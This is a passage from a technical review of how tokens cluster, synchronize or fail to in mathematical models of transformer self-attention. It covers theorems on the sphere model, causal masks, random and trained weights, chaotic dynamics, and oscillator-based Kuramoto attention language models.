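| Identity | QᵀK is positive definite | To the boundary of a convex polytope (a flat-sided solid), or to zero |
| Largest eigenvalue is real, positive and not repeated | The leading eigenvector has a positive attention score with itself | To at most three parallel hyperplanes |
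| Largest eigenvalue is positive and repeated, with V acting as a multiple of the identity on its directions | QᵀK is positive definite | To a polytope's boundary or zero in those directions, with the others left free |
| Minus the identity | QᵀK is the identity | To the origin, without rescaling |

In simulations of the identity case, the tokens almost always went to the corners of the polytope, and there were usually far fewer corners than tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues call the tokens at the corners "leaders" because they attract all the others.

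The hyperplane theorem's assumptions come closest to matching trained weights. Some of ALBERT's value matrices meet its condition on the eigenvalues, as do about 14 percent of random 128×128 matrices. But tokens on the same hyperplane agree in only one direction, so in a model whose states have 1,000 entries, they may differ in the other 999. The theorem therefore lets tokens stay far more varied than rank collapse does. The leaders are the tokens with the largest component, positive or negative, along the leading eigenvector of V.

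When each token's state is a single number, we can follow how leaders emerge. Let Q = K = 1 and V > 0, and place tokens at 3, 2 and −1. The token at 2 assigns them scores of 6, 4 and −2, which give weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. The states grow, and once all three have tripled, the first two scores are 54 and 36. The token that started at 2 now gives the leading token, at 9, about 66 million times as much weight as it gives itself. Tokens with negative states likewise come to give most of their weight to the leftmost token. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that in one dimension the attention matrix converges to a Boolean matrix, with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, except in at most one row. The limit usually has rank one or two.

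They also suggest that leaders are the tokens that carry the most information, citing attention pictures in the original transformer paper. The theorems do not establish this, because they identify leaders by position and size, and a token could have a large component along the leading eigenvector for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The polytope result is also hard to use for prediction, because the researchers know of no general way to find the corners except by running the dynamics. Predicting the leaders from the leading eigenvector would be more useful, because that requires only the weights and the starting states.

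### Why the sphere model ends in one cluster

On the sphere with identity weights, almost every starting arrangement converges to a single cluster in three or more dimensions, for every β ≥ 0. Johan Markdahl and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2018, in work on how separate machines can reach agreement, years before anyone applied it to transformers. *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter proof.

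The argument begins with the gradient flow described in the previous section. Because the energy always rises, tokens cannot circle forever, and a theorem by Stanisław Łojasiewicz implies that they converge to a stationary arrangement, in which nothing moves. In many stationary arrangements, the tokens are still separated. For example, when tokens sit at equal intervals around a circle, the pulls on each token from either side cancel. But if some small movement would raise the energy further, the arrangement is a saddle, and the set of starting points that lead to saddles has zero volume. The remaining step is to show that the energy has no local maximum other than the single cluster.

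For this step, Criscitiello and colleagues push all the tokens toward the same randomly chosen direction. Let t be the dot product of two token states in d dimensions. Averaged over all directions, the second derivative of t during the push is proportional to

(1 − t)(d − 2 − t).

When d is at least 3, this expression is positive unless t = 1, meaning the two tokens already coincide. The energy increases with every t, at an increasing rate. So at any stationary arrangement with separated tokens, some push raises the energy, and the arrangement cannot be a local maximum. On the circle, where d is 2, the expression becomes −t(1 − t). The argument fails there because this is negative for any two distinct tokens less than 90 degrees apart.

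The result took longer to prove on the circle. Geshkovski and colleagues first proved it for β below a constant divided by n, and for β above n²/π². Their argument for large β relies on the fact that the pull between two tokens peaks at a distance of about 1/√β. In a stable arrangement, every group of coinciding tokens must have a neighbor within that distance. If n such distances add up to less than half the circle, all the tokens lie in one half, and the outermost token is pulled only inward, so it can stay still only if all the tokens coincide. For 100 tokens, this requires β above roughly 1,000. Criscitiello and colleagues extended the lower range to β ≤ 1, which still left out most values of interest.

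*Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle* (Polyanskiy, Rigollet and Yao, 2025) closed the gap by proving convergence to one cluster for every β ≥ −0.16. (When β is negative, tokens attend most to those least like themselves.) The result holds with or without the softmax denominator, which changes each token's speed but not where the energy is maximized. Below β = −2/3, arrangements of separated tokens can be stable.

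These theorems depend on exactly how attraction varies with similarity. Criscitiello and colleagues constructed an attraction that is nearly zero until two tokens are similar enough and then grows steadily. On the circle, five or more such tokens can settle permanently into separated positions, each held in place by its neighbors. This cannot happen with the exponential in softmax, but the example shows that mutual attraction alone does not guarantee a single cluster.

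### How fast the tokens gather

Convergence in infinite time is of little use without a rate, and Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens converge exponentially fast when they all start in one open hemisphere. The token farthest from the center of the hemisphere can only move inward, because every other token is at least as close to the center and every attention weight is positive. The proof requires V to be the identity but allows any Q and K.

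Random tokens always satisfy the hemisphere condition if they don't outnumber the dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, any random prompt of up to 4,096 tokens satisfies it. At 8,192 tokens the probability is exactly one half, and it falls quickly as the prompt gets longer.

The guaranteed rate, however, is only about 1/(2n·exp(2β)). For 100 tokens and β = 1, the time scale is nearly 1,500. If one layer counts as one unit of time, no transformer is deep enough for the guarantee to matter. Actual convergence can be much faster, and starting with only two tokens helps show how fast.

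Let φ be the angle between them. Each token gives itself a score of β and the other a score of β cos φ, so the weight on the other is 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ))). Each moves toward the other at this weight times sin φ. The angle therefore shrinks at the rate

−dφ/dt = 2 sin φ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ))).

The table follows two tokens that start at right angles.

| β | Rate at 90 degrees (radians per unit of time) | Time to come within 10 degrees |
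|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.0007 | 195 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 1,130 |

At β = 10, the tokens would move only a quarter of a degree closer together over 48 layers, because each token attends almost entirely to itself.

At β = 10, two tokens that start 30 degrees apart approach each other at an initial rate of 0.21, more than 2,000 times the rate at 90 degrees, and come within 10 degrees of each other in about 1.6 units of time. High β therefore lets neighbors merge almost immediately, while the distances between groups barely change.

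### Clusters that last a long time

These two speeds produce metastable states, in which several tight clusters persist for a long time before they merge. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved this for tokens that start in well-separated groups. Suppose that each group fits in a small cap on the sphere, in which every token's dot product with the center is at least 1 − ε. Let α be the largest dot product between points in different caps, after slightly enlarging the caps. Provided the caps are small compared with the gaps between them and β is large enough, each group contracts nearly to a point, and no token leaves its enlarged cap before time

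T = (ε/n) exp((1 − α)β).

With five tokens, ε = 0.05, α = 0 and β = 20, the clusters last for at least 4.8 million units of time. As in the two-token case, the exponential dependence on β arises because attention between clusters shrinks exponentially as β grows.

The paper also follows five randomly placed tokens on a circle at β = 4. They form two clusters by about time 9, and these are still separate at about time 356. With five tokens, β = 4 is too small to meet the theorem's condition, so long-lived clusters evidently occur in more cases than the proof covers.

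We can also describe this behavior in terms of energy. Well-separated clusters are close to a saddle, where the energy is almost flat, so the gradient flow moves slowly. When two clusters come close enough, they attract each other strongly and merge, and the energy jumps. Plotted against time, the energy looks like a staircase. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026), a review of this research, describes a later theorem about the order of the jumps. In the limit of large β, the two closest clusters merge before any others move noticeably.

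On the circle, the number of early clusters grows roughly as √β. This fits the fact that the pull between tokens peaks at a distance of about 1/√β radians, since regions of that width divide the circle into a number of parts proportional to √β. In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens formed two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9. No comparable count exists for high-dimensional spheres, the case that matters for language models.

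Rigollet also shows that the sphere model is identical to a version of mean-shift, a long-used statistical algorithm for sorting data into groups. Mean-shift estimates a smooth density from the data and moves each point uphill toward the nearest peak. Rigollet suggests that the number of early clusters should match the number of peaks in the initial density. The dynamics may not add anything for interpretability if an ordinary clustering algorithm, applied to the token states at an early layer, predicts the later groups equally well without solving the differential equation.

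### More tokens, longer prompts

Two tokens are a poor guide to a prompt of 1,000. When n tokens all start at right angles to one another, symmetry keeps every pair at the same angle, and Geshkovski and colleagues reduce the whole system to one equation for the shared dot product ρ:

dρ/dt = 2 exp(βρ)(1 − ρ)((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (exp(β) + (n − 1) exp(βρ)).

For n = 2 this reduces to the two-token equation. For 1,000 tokens at β = 8, the solution brings every pair within 10 degrees by a time of about 12, compared with 195 for two tokens alone. At β = 10 the time is about 52 instead of 1,130. Each token still gives very little weight to any other, but the small pulls from the other 999 add up once those tokens share even a slight common direction. All the angles shrink together, so the system doesn't pass through a stage with several clusters.

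Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, and Geshkovski and colleagues prove that the equation describes them well if the number of dimensions is large enough for the given n and β. So the theory allows either a rapid collapse into one cluster or a long period with several clusters, depending on the starting positions, the number of tokens and β.

Rigollet derives a threshold for β in a single layer that rises with prompt length. If every pair among n tokens has the same dot product ρ, strictly between 0 and 1, the threshold is log n/(1 − ρ). Well below it, the outputs of attention all point in nearly the same direction, while well above it, each token attends almost only to itself. For ρ = 0.5 the threshold is about 14 with 1,000 tokens and 23 with 100,000, so the same β can be above the threshold for a short prompt and below it for a long one. Some long-context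 models scale their attention scores with log n. The theorem describes the output of attention before the skip connection adds it to the old state, so even below the threshold the tokens themselves don't become identical in one layer.

The size of β relative to the size of the model also matters. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) studies a model in which the number of tokens N and the number of dimensions grow together. Token states have length √N and scores are divided by √N, much as in a real transformer, so β in this model corresponds to β√N on the unit sphere. Tokens cannot attend to themselves, and a cluster needs at least two members to survive.

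What protects a cluster in this model is its overlap gap Δ, the amount by which the similarity within the cluster exceeds its similarity to the nearest other cluster. The time before small clusters merge scales as

exp(β√N·Δ)/(γN),

where γ is the size of each update (0.3 in most of their simulations). For N = 1,024, β = 1 and Δ = 1, this is about 260 billion steps. Simulations with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens followed the predicted scaling.

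Gao and colleagues found that tokens starting from random states all collapsed together at low β, formed one large cluster and many small ones at intermediate β, and formed only small clusters at high β. The result also depends on which limit one takes first. If the number of tokens is fixed and time goes to infinity, the clusters can eventually merge into one. If the number of tokens goes to infinity first, the leakage between clusters vanishes and they never merge. A proof that all tokens end in one cluster and a proof that many clusters are stable can therefore both be correct.

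### What to expect from a few dozen layers

A transformer has a fixed, fairly small number of layers, so the early stages of these dynamics matter more for it than the final state. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) draws the same conclusion, because the time needed to reach the final state grows at least exponentially in √β.

We can roughly estimate β for a trained model from the size of its heads. If queries and keys have 64 entries of typical size 1, their lengths are about 8, so their dot product is about 64 times the cosine of the angle between them. The original transformer divides this by 8, which gives β ≈ 8 on the unit sphere. Trained weights can make β larger or smaller in any given head.

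At β = 8, two tokens that start 70 degrees apart come within 10 degrees of each other after about 18 units of time, while two that start 90 degrees apart need 195. If one layer equals one unit of time, a 24-layer network would merge the closer pair and leave the other almost unchanged. It would merge 1,000 tokens that start at right angles to each other in about half its depth. Equating a layer with a unit of time holds only if the output vector of attention is about as long as the state vector it is added to.

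Tokens may cluster more slowly in most current language models, which normalize before attention. The residual stream in these models grows with depth, so later layers turn each token's state less. For tokens at equal angles to one another, Rigollet reports that the remaining difference 1 − ρ falls as exp(−2t) when the model normalizes after attention, but only as 1/t² when it normalizes before. Between times 10 and 20, the difference would shrink by a factor of about 500 million in the first case and by a factor of four in the second.

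For a network of this depth, the identity-weight theory predicts that similar tokens merge within a few layers, that the closest groups merge next, and that a higher β leaves more groups at the last layer. A single cluster should appear only if β is low or the prompt is long for that β. Researchers can test each prediction by recording token states at each layer, as Geshkovski and colleagues did for one paragraph in ALBERT.

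The theory explains much less about why particular tokens belong together. With identity weights, the starting vectors determine every later grouping, and attention can only reduce the differences between tokens that are already similar. If nothing encodes word order, two occurrences of "bank" start at the same point and can never separate, even if one means a riverbank and the other a lender.

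## Theory: how masks, noise, general weights and training change the clustering

The theorem that all tokens end in a single cluster assumes that every token attends to every other, that the OV matrix is the identity in every layer, and that only attention moves the tokens. Deployed language models do not meet these conditions. Mathematicians have dropped these assumptions one or two at a time and found that tokens may instead end at two opposite points, circle forever, or leave their cluster shortly before the last layer.

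### Causal masks

Under a causal mask, a later token moves toward earlier ones but does not affect them. Because the attraction is one-sided, the system is no longer a gradient flow, and the energy argument for a single cluster no longer applies. But we can analyze the tokens in order, since the first moves independently of the others, the second depends only on the first, and so on.

If the OV matrix is the identity, the first token never moves. It attends only to itself, so its update points along its own direction, which doesn't move it on the sphere. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* proves that, from almost every starting arrangement, all the other tokens converge to the first token's position. The proof needs only positive attention weights that vary smoothly with the states, so it covers every QK matrix and every β.

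Many language models put the same marker at the start of every text. In this idealized model, such a marker would draw the tokens of every prompt to the same point, so the final state would hold no information about the prompt. But as with full attention, that state can take far too long to reach. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle at β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and barely moved between then and time 500.

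The mask also makes it easier to predict where these early clusters will form. We can go through the tokens in order and mark one as a center if it starts more than a distance δ from every earlier center. This resembles Alfréd Rényi's 1958 parking problem, in which cars arrive one at a time and park only where there is room. With δ = 4/√β, about 29 degrees in this simulation, the centers quickly attracted a large fraction of the tokens. Some centers drifted and merged, because a center can have earlier non-center tokens nearby.

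A token that starts far from all earlier tokens hardly moves for some time. At β = 64, if the fifth token starts at least 0.6 radians from the four before it, the paper proves that it stays within 0.05 radians of its starting point for about 50 units of time. For the hundredth token, the same guarantee lasts only 2.5 units. The paper also proves that tokens converge to well-separated centers if the centers never move, but it gives no limit on how long this takes, so it does not prove that clusters form before their centers drift away.

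Unlike most clustering results, this one identifies particular tokens in advance, from their order and starting positions. It is harder to apply in high dimensions because the number of centers grows as β^((d−1)/2), where d is the number of entries in a token state. At β = 8 and d = 1,000, that is far more than the number of tokens in any prompt, so nearly every token would be its own center. The paper conjectures that the OV matrix first pulls the tokens into a space of much lower dimension, and that this dimension would replace d in the formula.

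### Other OV matrices

For a general OV matrix V, the first token moves according to dx/dt = P(Vx). Suppose V scales a direction ξ by a factor λ₁ and a perpendicular direction by a smaller factor λ₂. If the token lies in the plane of these two directions, at an angle θ from ξ, then tan θ shrinks as exp(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t). With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5, a token that starts 80 degrees from ξ is about 2 degrees away at time 10. A token that starts at 100 degrees moves toward −ξ instead.

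Earlier tokens also influence later ones, attracting them if the largest eigenvalue is positive and repelling them if it is negative. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* uses these two influences to predict where the tokens end up. The QK matrix and β affect the tokens' paths but, according to these predictions, not the kind of arrangement they reach.

| Largest eigenvalue of the OV matrix | Predicted end state |
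|---|---|
| Positive, the same in all directions | All tokens at the first token's starting point |
| Positive, shared by several directions | All tokens at one point in the space those directions span |
| Positive, with a single direction ξ | Each token at ξ or −ξ |
| Negative, shared by several directions | Tokens scattered around the space those directions span |
| Negative, with a single direction ξ | Two loose clouds around ξ and −ξ |

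The paper proves only the first row. It supports the others with partial arguments and simulations of 32 tokens.

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, partly prove the prediction of two opposite clusters. Their main theorem shows that if all the tokens before the last one have converged to ξ or −ξ, then, except on one trajectory, the last token comes arbitrarily close to ξ or −ξ again and again. This is weaker than convergence, since the token could in principle move away between visits. They also show that the largest eigenvalue has to be positive, by constructing a two-token example with a negative one in which the second token settles somewhere other than ξ or −ξ.

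The theorem allows the weights to change with depth, as they do in most transformers. Nguyen and colleagues explain the effect of these changes by comparing a token to a ball on a hill, with ξ on one side and −ξ on the other. The ball rolls down one side if the hill stays still, but it can remain near the middle if the top moves back and forth quickly enough. The theorem rules this out by requiring the weights to settle with depth. It also requires a symmetric OV matrix whose eigenvectors are the same in every layer, and a QK matrix that does not mix ξ with the other directions. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that pretrained transformers are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly.

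They offer a GPT-3 fine-tuning result as further evidence that the value matrix determines where tokens go. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, adapting only the value matrices gave 73.0 percent accuracy, compared with 70.4 for the query matrices and 70.0 for the key matrices. But on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, values and queries tied at 91.0 percent. Value matrices also determine what a head copies, so they could matter for fine-tuning even if tokens never clustered.

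### Normalization and prompt length

The sphere model normalizes tokens after attention, while most current language models normalize before it and let the residual stream grow. Rigollet compares the two by separating each state into a length r_i and a direction u_i, a vector of length one. The direction changes at the rate

du_i/dt = P(a_i)/s_i,

where a_i is the output of attention. If normalization comes after attention, s_i is 1. If it comes before, s_i is r_i, so long states turn slowly.

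This explains the difference between exponential clustering and clustering at the rate 1/t². When the tokens nearly agree, attention adds a vector of length about 1 in almost the same direction at every step, so r_i grows roughly as t. If ρ is the dot product between two token directions, the remaining difference 1 − ρ then shrinks at a rate of 2(1 − ρ)/t instead of 2(1 − ρ), which makes it proportional to 1/t². Rigollet cites a proof that the tokens still end in one cluster, so the position of the normalization affects only the speed.

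The difference is large over a realistic number of layers. If a state starts with length 1 and gains about 1 per layer, 24 layers turn it only as far as it would turn in 3.2 units of time in the sphere model. At β = 8, the two tokens from the earlier example that start 70 degrees apart need about 18 units to come together, so they would still be far apart at the last layer. Researchers would therefore have to measure how quickly a trained model's residual stream grows before applying the clustering rates to it.

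Rigollet's threshold, β = log n/(1 − ρ), rises with the prompt length n. A token's weight on itself is proportional to exp(β), and its total weight on the other n − 1 tokens is proportional to (n − 1)exp(βρ). For long prompts, the threshold is the β at which these two weights are approximately equal.

At the threshold, the output is half the token's own state and half the common average. The dot product between two output directions is then 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ). For ρ = 0.5 this is 0.8, compared with 1 well below the threshold and 0.5 well above it. Rigollet names Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT as long-context systems that make β grow with log n, which prevents attention from becoming a uniform average as prompts get longer.

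### Random OV matrices

Before training, the weights are random and differ from layer to layer. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) model this in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* by drawing a new random value matrix for each layer, while keeping the query and key matrices fixed and leaving out the feed-forward blocks. They divide each update by √L, where L is the number of layers, because independent random updates partly cancel and their sum grows only as √L. As L increases, the tokens' paths approach a continuous random process in which all tokens share the same noise.

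All tokens in a layer share the same noise because they pass through the same random matrix. Two tokens at the same point have the same attention output, so they receive the same random push and stay together. Two tokens at opposite points have opposite outputs and receive opposite pushes, so they stay opposite. If each token had independent noise, as in the noisy models that Rigollet reviews, neither arrangement would hold exactly.

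For two tokens and an identity QK matrix, Fedorov and colleagues prove that these are the only possible outcomes. Which of them can occur depends on β and the number of dimensions d:

- If d − 2 ≥ cosh(2β), the tokens always end at the same point.
- If d − 2 < cosh(2β), they may end at the same point or at opposite points, each with positive probability.

The function cosh(2β) is the average of exp(2β) and exp(−2β), so it grows quickly, and the threshold β therefore rises slowly with dimension. It is about 1.4 for 10 dimensions, 3.5 for 512 and 4.5 for 4,096. A head in the original transformer has a β of about 8, by a rough estimate, which is above all three. The paper describes noise as preventing collapse, which is too strong for the two-token result. Collapse to one point is certain below the threshold and still possible above it, and the theorem does not give the probability that the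 tokens end at opposite points instead. Even two opposite tokens lie on a single line, so the matrix of their states still has rank one.

Simulations in 4 to 10 dimensions, with 40,000 runs per setting, showed a sharp change near the predicted threshold. Opposite pairs also appeared and persisted in simulations with three or more tokens, but no one has proved that they are stable.

Training tends to make successive layers more alike. As a first step toward trained models, Fedorov and colleagues gave every layer the same identity value matrix and added a random multiple of the identity, of typical size ε, in each layer. They omitted the softmax denominator. Two tokens then always meet if ε² is less than 2exp(−β) and always end up opposite if it is greater. The threshold for ε falls from 0.86 at β = 1 to 0.026 at β = 8, because distant tokens attract each other so weakly at high β that very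 little noise is enough to change the result.

Fedorov and colleagues also tested whether starting with random value matrices helps a network learn. They trained an image classifier with 128 attention layers and no feed-forward blocks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Over five runs, networks that started with independent random value matrices reached higher accuracy than networks that started with the identity in every layer. Training could change the matrices in both versions. Reduced clustering may not explain the improvement, because starting every layer with the same matrix could also slow learning in other ways.

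Noise can also break up a cluster after it has formed. Gao and colleagues took a tight cluster of 4,096 tokens and moved each token once, by a distance ε in a random direction. Because the softmax ignores the part of the scores that all the tokens share, only differences proportional to βε² remain. When βε² was small, the tokens came back together, but when it was large, they split into many small clusters that all pointed in roughly the same direction. Someone who measured only the average similarity between tokens might then conclude that they formed one cluster, even though each was attending to just a few others.

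### When there is no energy function

The sphere model's energy function, which guarantees that the tokens come to rest, requires the QK and OV matrices to be symmetric and equal. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) drops this requirement and studies three tokens on a circle, with weights that stay constant over time.

The simplest new behavior occurs when the OV matrix has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, so it rotates vectors as well as stretching them. If the three tokens coincide, attention gives them all the same output, and they circle together forever with period 2π/κ. Mireles James proves that, for any QK matrix and β, this orbit attracts nearby tokens when a is positive and repels them when a is negative. Tokens can therefore form a cluster that never stops moving. Rotation is common among random matrices, few of which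 have a real, positive leading eigenvalue.

When the shared orbit repels, the motion can be much more complicated. In one example, with a = −0.05, κ = 2.3 and an asymmetric QK matrix, Mireles James found that the tokens move in a regular, nearly repeating pattern at β = 0.1. At β = 1.25, the largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.11, and a positive value is numerical evidence of chaos, but not proof.

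Mireles James then built a system of 60 tokens from twenty such groups of three. One attention head acted within groups and a weaker one connected them. Twenty separate groups would have twenty directions in which small differences grow at a rate above 0.01, but the connected system had 26. With two groups and moderately strong coupling, using separate heads for interactions within and between groups produced chaos, while using a single head for both appeared to produce a repeating orbit.

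These results show that attention does not always settle down, but they are weaker evidence about transformers with a few dozen layers. The simulations ran for more than 10,000 units of time, but a small difference growing at a rate of 0.11 increases only about 14-fold in 24 units. The example also rotates states by about 130 degrees per unit of time, which is too fast for a single layer to approximate one unit accurately. Mireles James chose the weights to produce complicated motion, whereas Tomihari and Karakida found exponents near zero in the looped models that performed well.

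Mireles James conjectures that clusters could last a long time even without an energy function, because tokens linger near saddle-type sets, which attract them from some directions and repel them in others. With an energy function, such a set consists of stationary points, but in general it could be a repeating orbit or a chaotic set. If researchers could locate these sets in a trained model, they might be able to predict when its clusters would break up. Mireles James leaves open whether trained models contain them.

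### Training the feed-forward blocks

The theorems above take the weights as given. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) study how training changes the clustering. They keep the attention weights fixed and train only the feed-forward blocks.

Their model describes a very large number of tokens by a distribution μ_t, which gives the share of tokens in each region of the sphere at depth t. Each token also receives a little independent noise. The QK and OV matrices are both equal to a symmetric matrix A with positive eigenvalues, the largest of which, λ₁, belongs to a single direction. The feed-forward block at depth t moves a token x by W_t σ(x), where the function σ is fixed and training sets the matrix W_t. The goal of training is to minimize

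J(W) = ℓ(μ_T) + (λ/2) ∫₀ᵀ ‖W_t‖² dt.

The loss ℓ depends only on where the tokens are at the final depth T. The second term penalizes large weights, as weight decay does in ordinary training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the feed-forward blocks do nothing, attention and noise together lower an energy. It has two lowest points, which are tight clouds of tokens around the leading eigenvector of A and around its opposite. Let Δ(μ_t) be the amount by which the energy at depth t exceeds this minimum. Isobe and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently deep network with the best possible feed-forward weights,

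Δ(μ_t) ≤ C(exp(−at) + exp(−a(T − t))),

where C and a are positive constants that do not depend on the depth. The first exponential shrinks with distance from the input and the second with distance from the output, so the tokens must be close to a clustered state everywhere except near the two ends. With C = 1, a = 0.5 and T = 24, for example, the bound is about 1 at either end, 0.37 two units before the output and 0.005 in the middle.

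The tokens therefore cluster in the early layers, stay clustered for a long stretch of layers, and may leave the cluster near the last layers. Control theorists call this pattern a turnpike, because a driver on a long trip spends most of it on the highway and uses local roads only at the beginning and end.

The escape comes late because attention pulls displaced tokens back toward the cluster. If a feed-forward block pushes them away in the middle of the network, most of the effect has disappeared by the time they reach the output. The same push in the last layers incurs the same weight penalty but changes the loss far more. When training starts from zero feed-forward weights and clustered tokens, the gradient shrinks exponentially with distance from the output, so the first step of gradient descent mainly affects the last layers. Isobe and colleagues prove that this single step can raise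 the energy there.

The formula above is an upper limit, so escape is possible but not guaranteed. If small movements away from the cluster don't change the loss, the first training step does not push the tokens out of it. The theorem also requires that the loss not vary too much relative to the weight penalty and that the tokens start with some bias toward a cluster, which excludes tokens that start almost evenly spread over the sphere.

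Isobe and colleagues simulated 64 tokens on a circle up to T = 80 to see what happens between the first step and the best possible weights. The tokens started near the leading eigenvector of A, and in one set of runs the loss favored directions at right angles to it. The tokens stayed clustered for most of the depth and turned toward the target near the end. They turned more sharply when the second eigenvalue of A was smaller relative to the first. With another loss, based on predicting an unordered set of words, the strength and timing of the turn depended on the words' positions on the circle.

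In this small system, all three phases appeared in all 20 runs at the standard settings, including runs without noise. Increasing the depth from 40 to 120 lengthened the plateau but not the phases at either end. Strong noise disrupted the plateau. Isobe and colleagues state that the simulations do not verify the theorem's numerical conditions and are not measurements on pretrained transformers. They point to layer-removal experiments as a qualitative parallel but do not claim that their model explains those results.

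In the theorem, the best feed-forward weights are exponentially small everywhere except near the output, which would be easy to check in a trained model. Because feed-forward blocks hold most of a transformer's parameters, a model that followed this pattern would leave a large share of them nearly unused. If the middle blocks of a trained model have large weights and change the token states substantially, the theorem does not describe that model, even if its states cluster in the middle and spread out at the end. One likely reason for a mismatch is that ordinary training also changes the attention weights, which the theorem holds fixed.

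### Choosing the theorem before the data

If the conclusion changes with every assumption, the theory may not be able to guide interpretation at all. Someone who looked at a model's token states first could probably find a theorem to match them, whether they formed one cluster, two clusters, a rotating cluster or none, but the match would not explain the model.

Many of these differences depend on the weights, which researchers can read before running the model. The expected end state depends on the sign of the OV matrix's largest eigenvalue and on whether that eigenvalue is real or complex. Researchers can also compare the leading eigenvectors of successive layers by taking their dot products. If the eigenvectors point in unrelated directions, the tokens have no common ξ to approach, and the two-cluster theorem does not apply. Checking other conditions requires activations as well. For instance,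 researchers need the similarity between a prompt's tokens to tell whether the prompt is above or below the long-context threshold. In each case, the resulting prediction can be tested and may turn out to be wrong.

A trained transformer violates all of these assumptions at once, but each theorem relaxes only a few. Nguyen and colleagues include a causal mask but no feed-forward blocks. Isobe and colleagues include trained feed-forward blocks, but their proof relies on an energy function that a mask would remove. If a prediction failed in a large model, it would be hard to tell which part missing from the theory was responsible. Small models would be more informative, because researchers could train matched versions with and without a mask, or with attention weights fixed and free, and see which change made the prediction fail.

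## Experiments: language models built from coupled oscillators

Some researchers have built and trained models whose attention layers obey oscillator equations by construction, rather than testing the synchronization theorems on existing transformers. It is not yet clear how well these models work or whether the equations help people understand what the models have learned.

### Token states as angles

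In *Kuramoto Attention*, Nunley (2026) built a language model in which each token state is a list of angles, 176 in the smaller version. Each angle marks a point on its own circle. Every character in the vocabulary starts with a learned set of angles, and the model scores each possible next character by comparing the final angles with another learned set.

Attention scores measure how well the angles of two tokens agree. If θ_t,c is angle number c of token t, and k is the number of angles, the score from token t to an earlier token u is

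s_tu = (β/√k) Σ_c g_c cos(θ_t,c − θ_u,c + ω_c(t − u)).

The positive weight g_c depends on both tokens and determines how much angle c counts, which is the role of the QK matrix in a transformer. The learned rate ω_c shifts the comparison in proportion to the distance between the tokens, so it encodes word order. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights A_tu.

The layer has no OV matrix. Each angle of token t moves in the direction

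a_t,c = Σ_u A_tu sin(θ_u,c − θ_t,c),

which is the coupling term of the Kuramoto model, with attention weights as the coupling strengths. Suppose a token at 0 degrees gives half its attention to a token at 30 degrees and half to one at 90. Its pull is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and repeated steps with the same weights would bring it to 60 degrees, midway between them.

With fixed weights, the update moves down the gradient of the energy −Σ_u A_tu Σ_c cos(θ_t,c − θ_u,c). But the next layer computes new weights, so the layers don't all descend the same energy, just as the layers in a stack of different Hopfield updates don't.

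Before the token moves, a learned gate multiplies each angle's movement by a number, and a negative number turns attraction into repulsion. Another step limits the total movement. An ordinary feed-forward block then changes the angles again. Attention and the gates use all the angles to determine how far each one moves, but only the feed-forward block can add the value of one angle to another.

### Local agreement without collapse

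Nunley trained the model to predict the next character in enwik8, the first 100 million characters of English Wikipedia, and compared it with transformers of the same size. Both had four layers with one head each. The loss is in bits per character, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 1 bit is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely characters.

With one million parameters, the transformer did better, reaching 1.616 bits against 1.637 for Kuramoto attention. With five million, five of the six Kuramoto runs averaged 1.449, against 1.456 for the transformer, but the sixth run's training went wrong in the first epoch and it finished at 1.546. On Python code, the transformer was better at one million parameters and Kuramoto attention was better at five million, with 1.130 bits against 1.142. Kuramoto attention trained about half as fast as the transformer.

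Nunley also tested the model with parts replaced or removed. Replacing the synchronization step with a learned value projection raised the loss by 0.25 bits, and removing the feed-forward block, the only block that doesn't involve oscillators, raised it by 0.27 bits. Both parts clearly matter in this design.

Nunley measured synchronization by averaging the points on the circle that a token attends to, weighted by attention, and taking the length of the average. The length is 1 if the points coincide and 0 if they cancel out. In a trained model with one million parameters, this local coherence stayed near 1 in every layer, but the same measure computed over all tokens with equal weights fell with depth. The tokens therefore became more varied overall, whereas identity-weight theory predicts that they collapse. One likely reason is that the gates can push angles apart and the feed-forward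 block can move them in any direction.

High local coherence does not by itself establish synchronization, because a token that gives nearly all its attention to one token, or to itself, has a local coherence close to 1 no matter how the other tokens are arranged. Assigning the same attention weights to randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the coherence comes from this effect, but Nunley compared local coherence only with the average over all tokens.

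### What attraction leaves out

In *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization*, Nunley (2026) sorted the characters in the validation text by copy depth to find out why Kuramoto attention trailed the transformer. Copy depth is the length of the longest stretch that ends at a given character and also appears earlier in the same 256-character window. For example, if the longest such stretch is "the Danu", the copy depth at "u" is 8, and the earlier passage suggests that "b" comes next.

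Kuramoto attention did worse than the transformer at every depth. The gap was by far the largest at depths of 16 to 23, where it averaged 0.423 bits, which means the transformer gave the correct character about 1.3 times as much probability. Kuramoto attention did badly where it could have copied the answer from its context.

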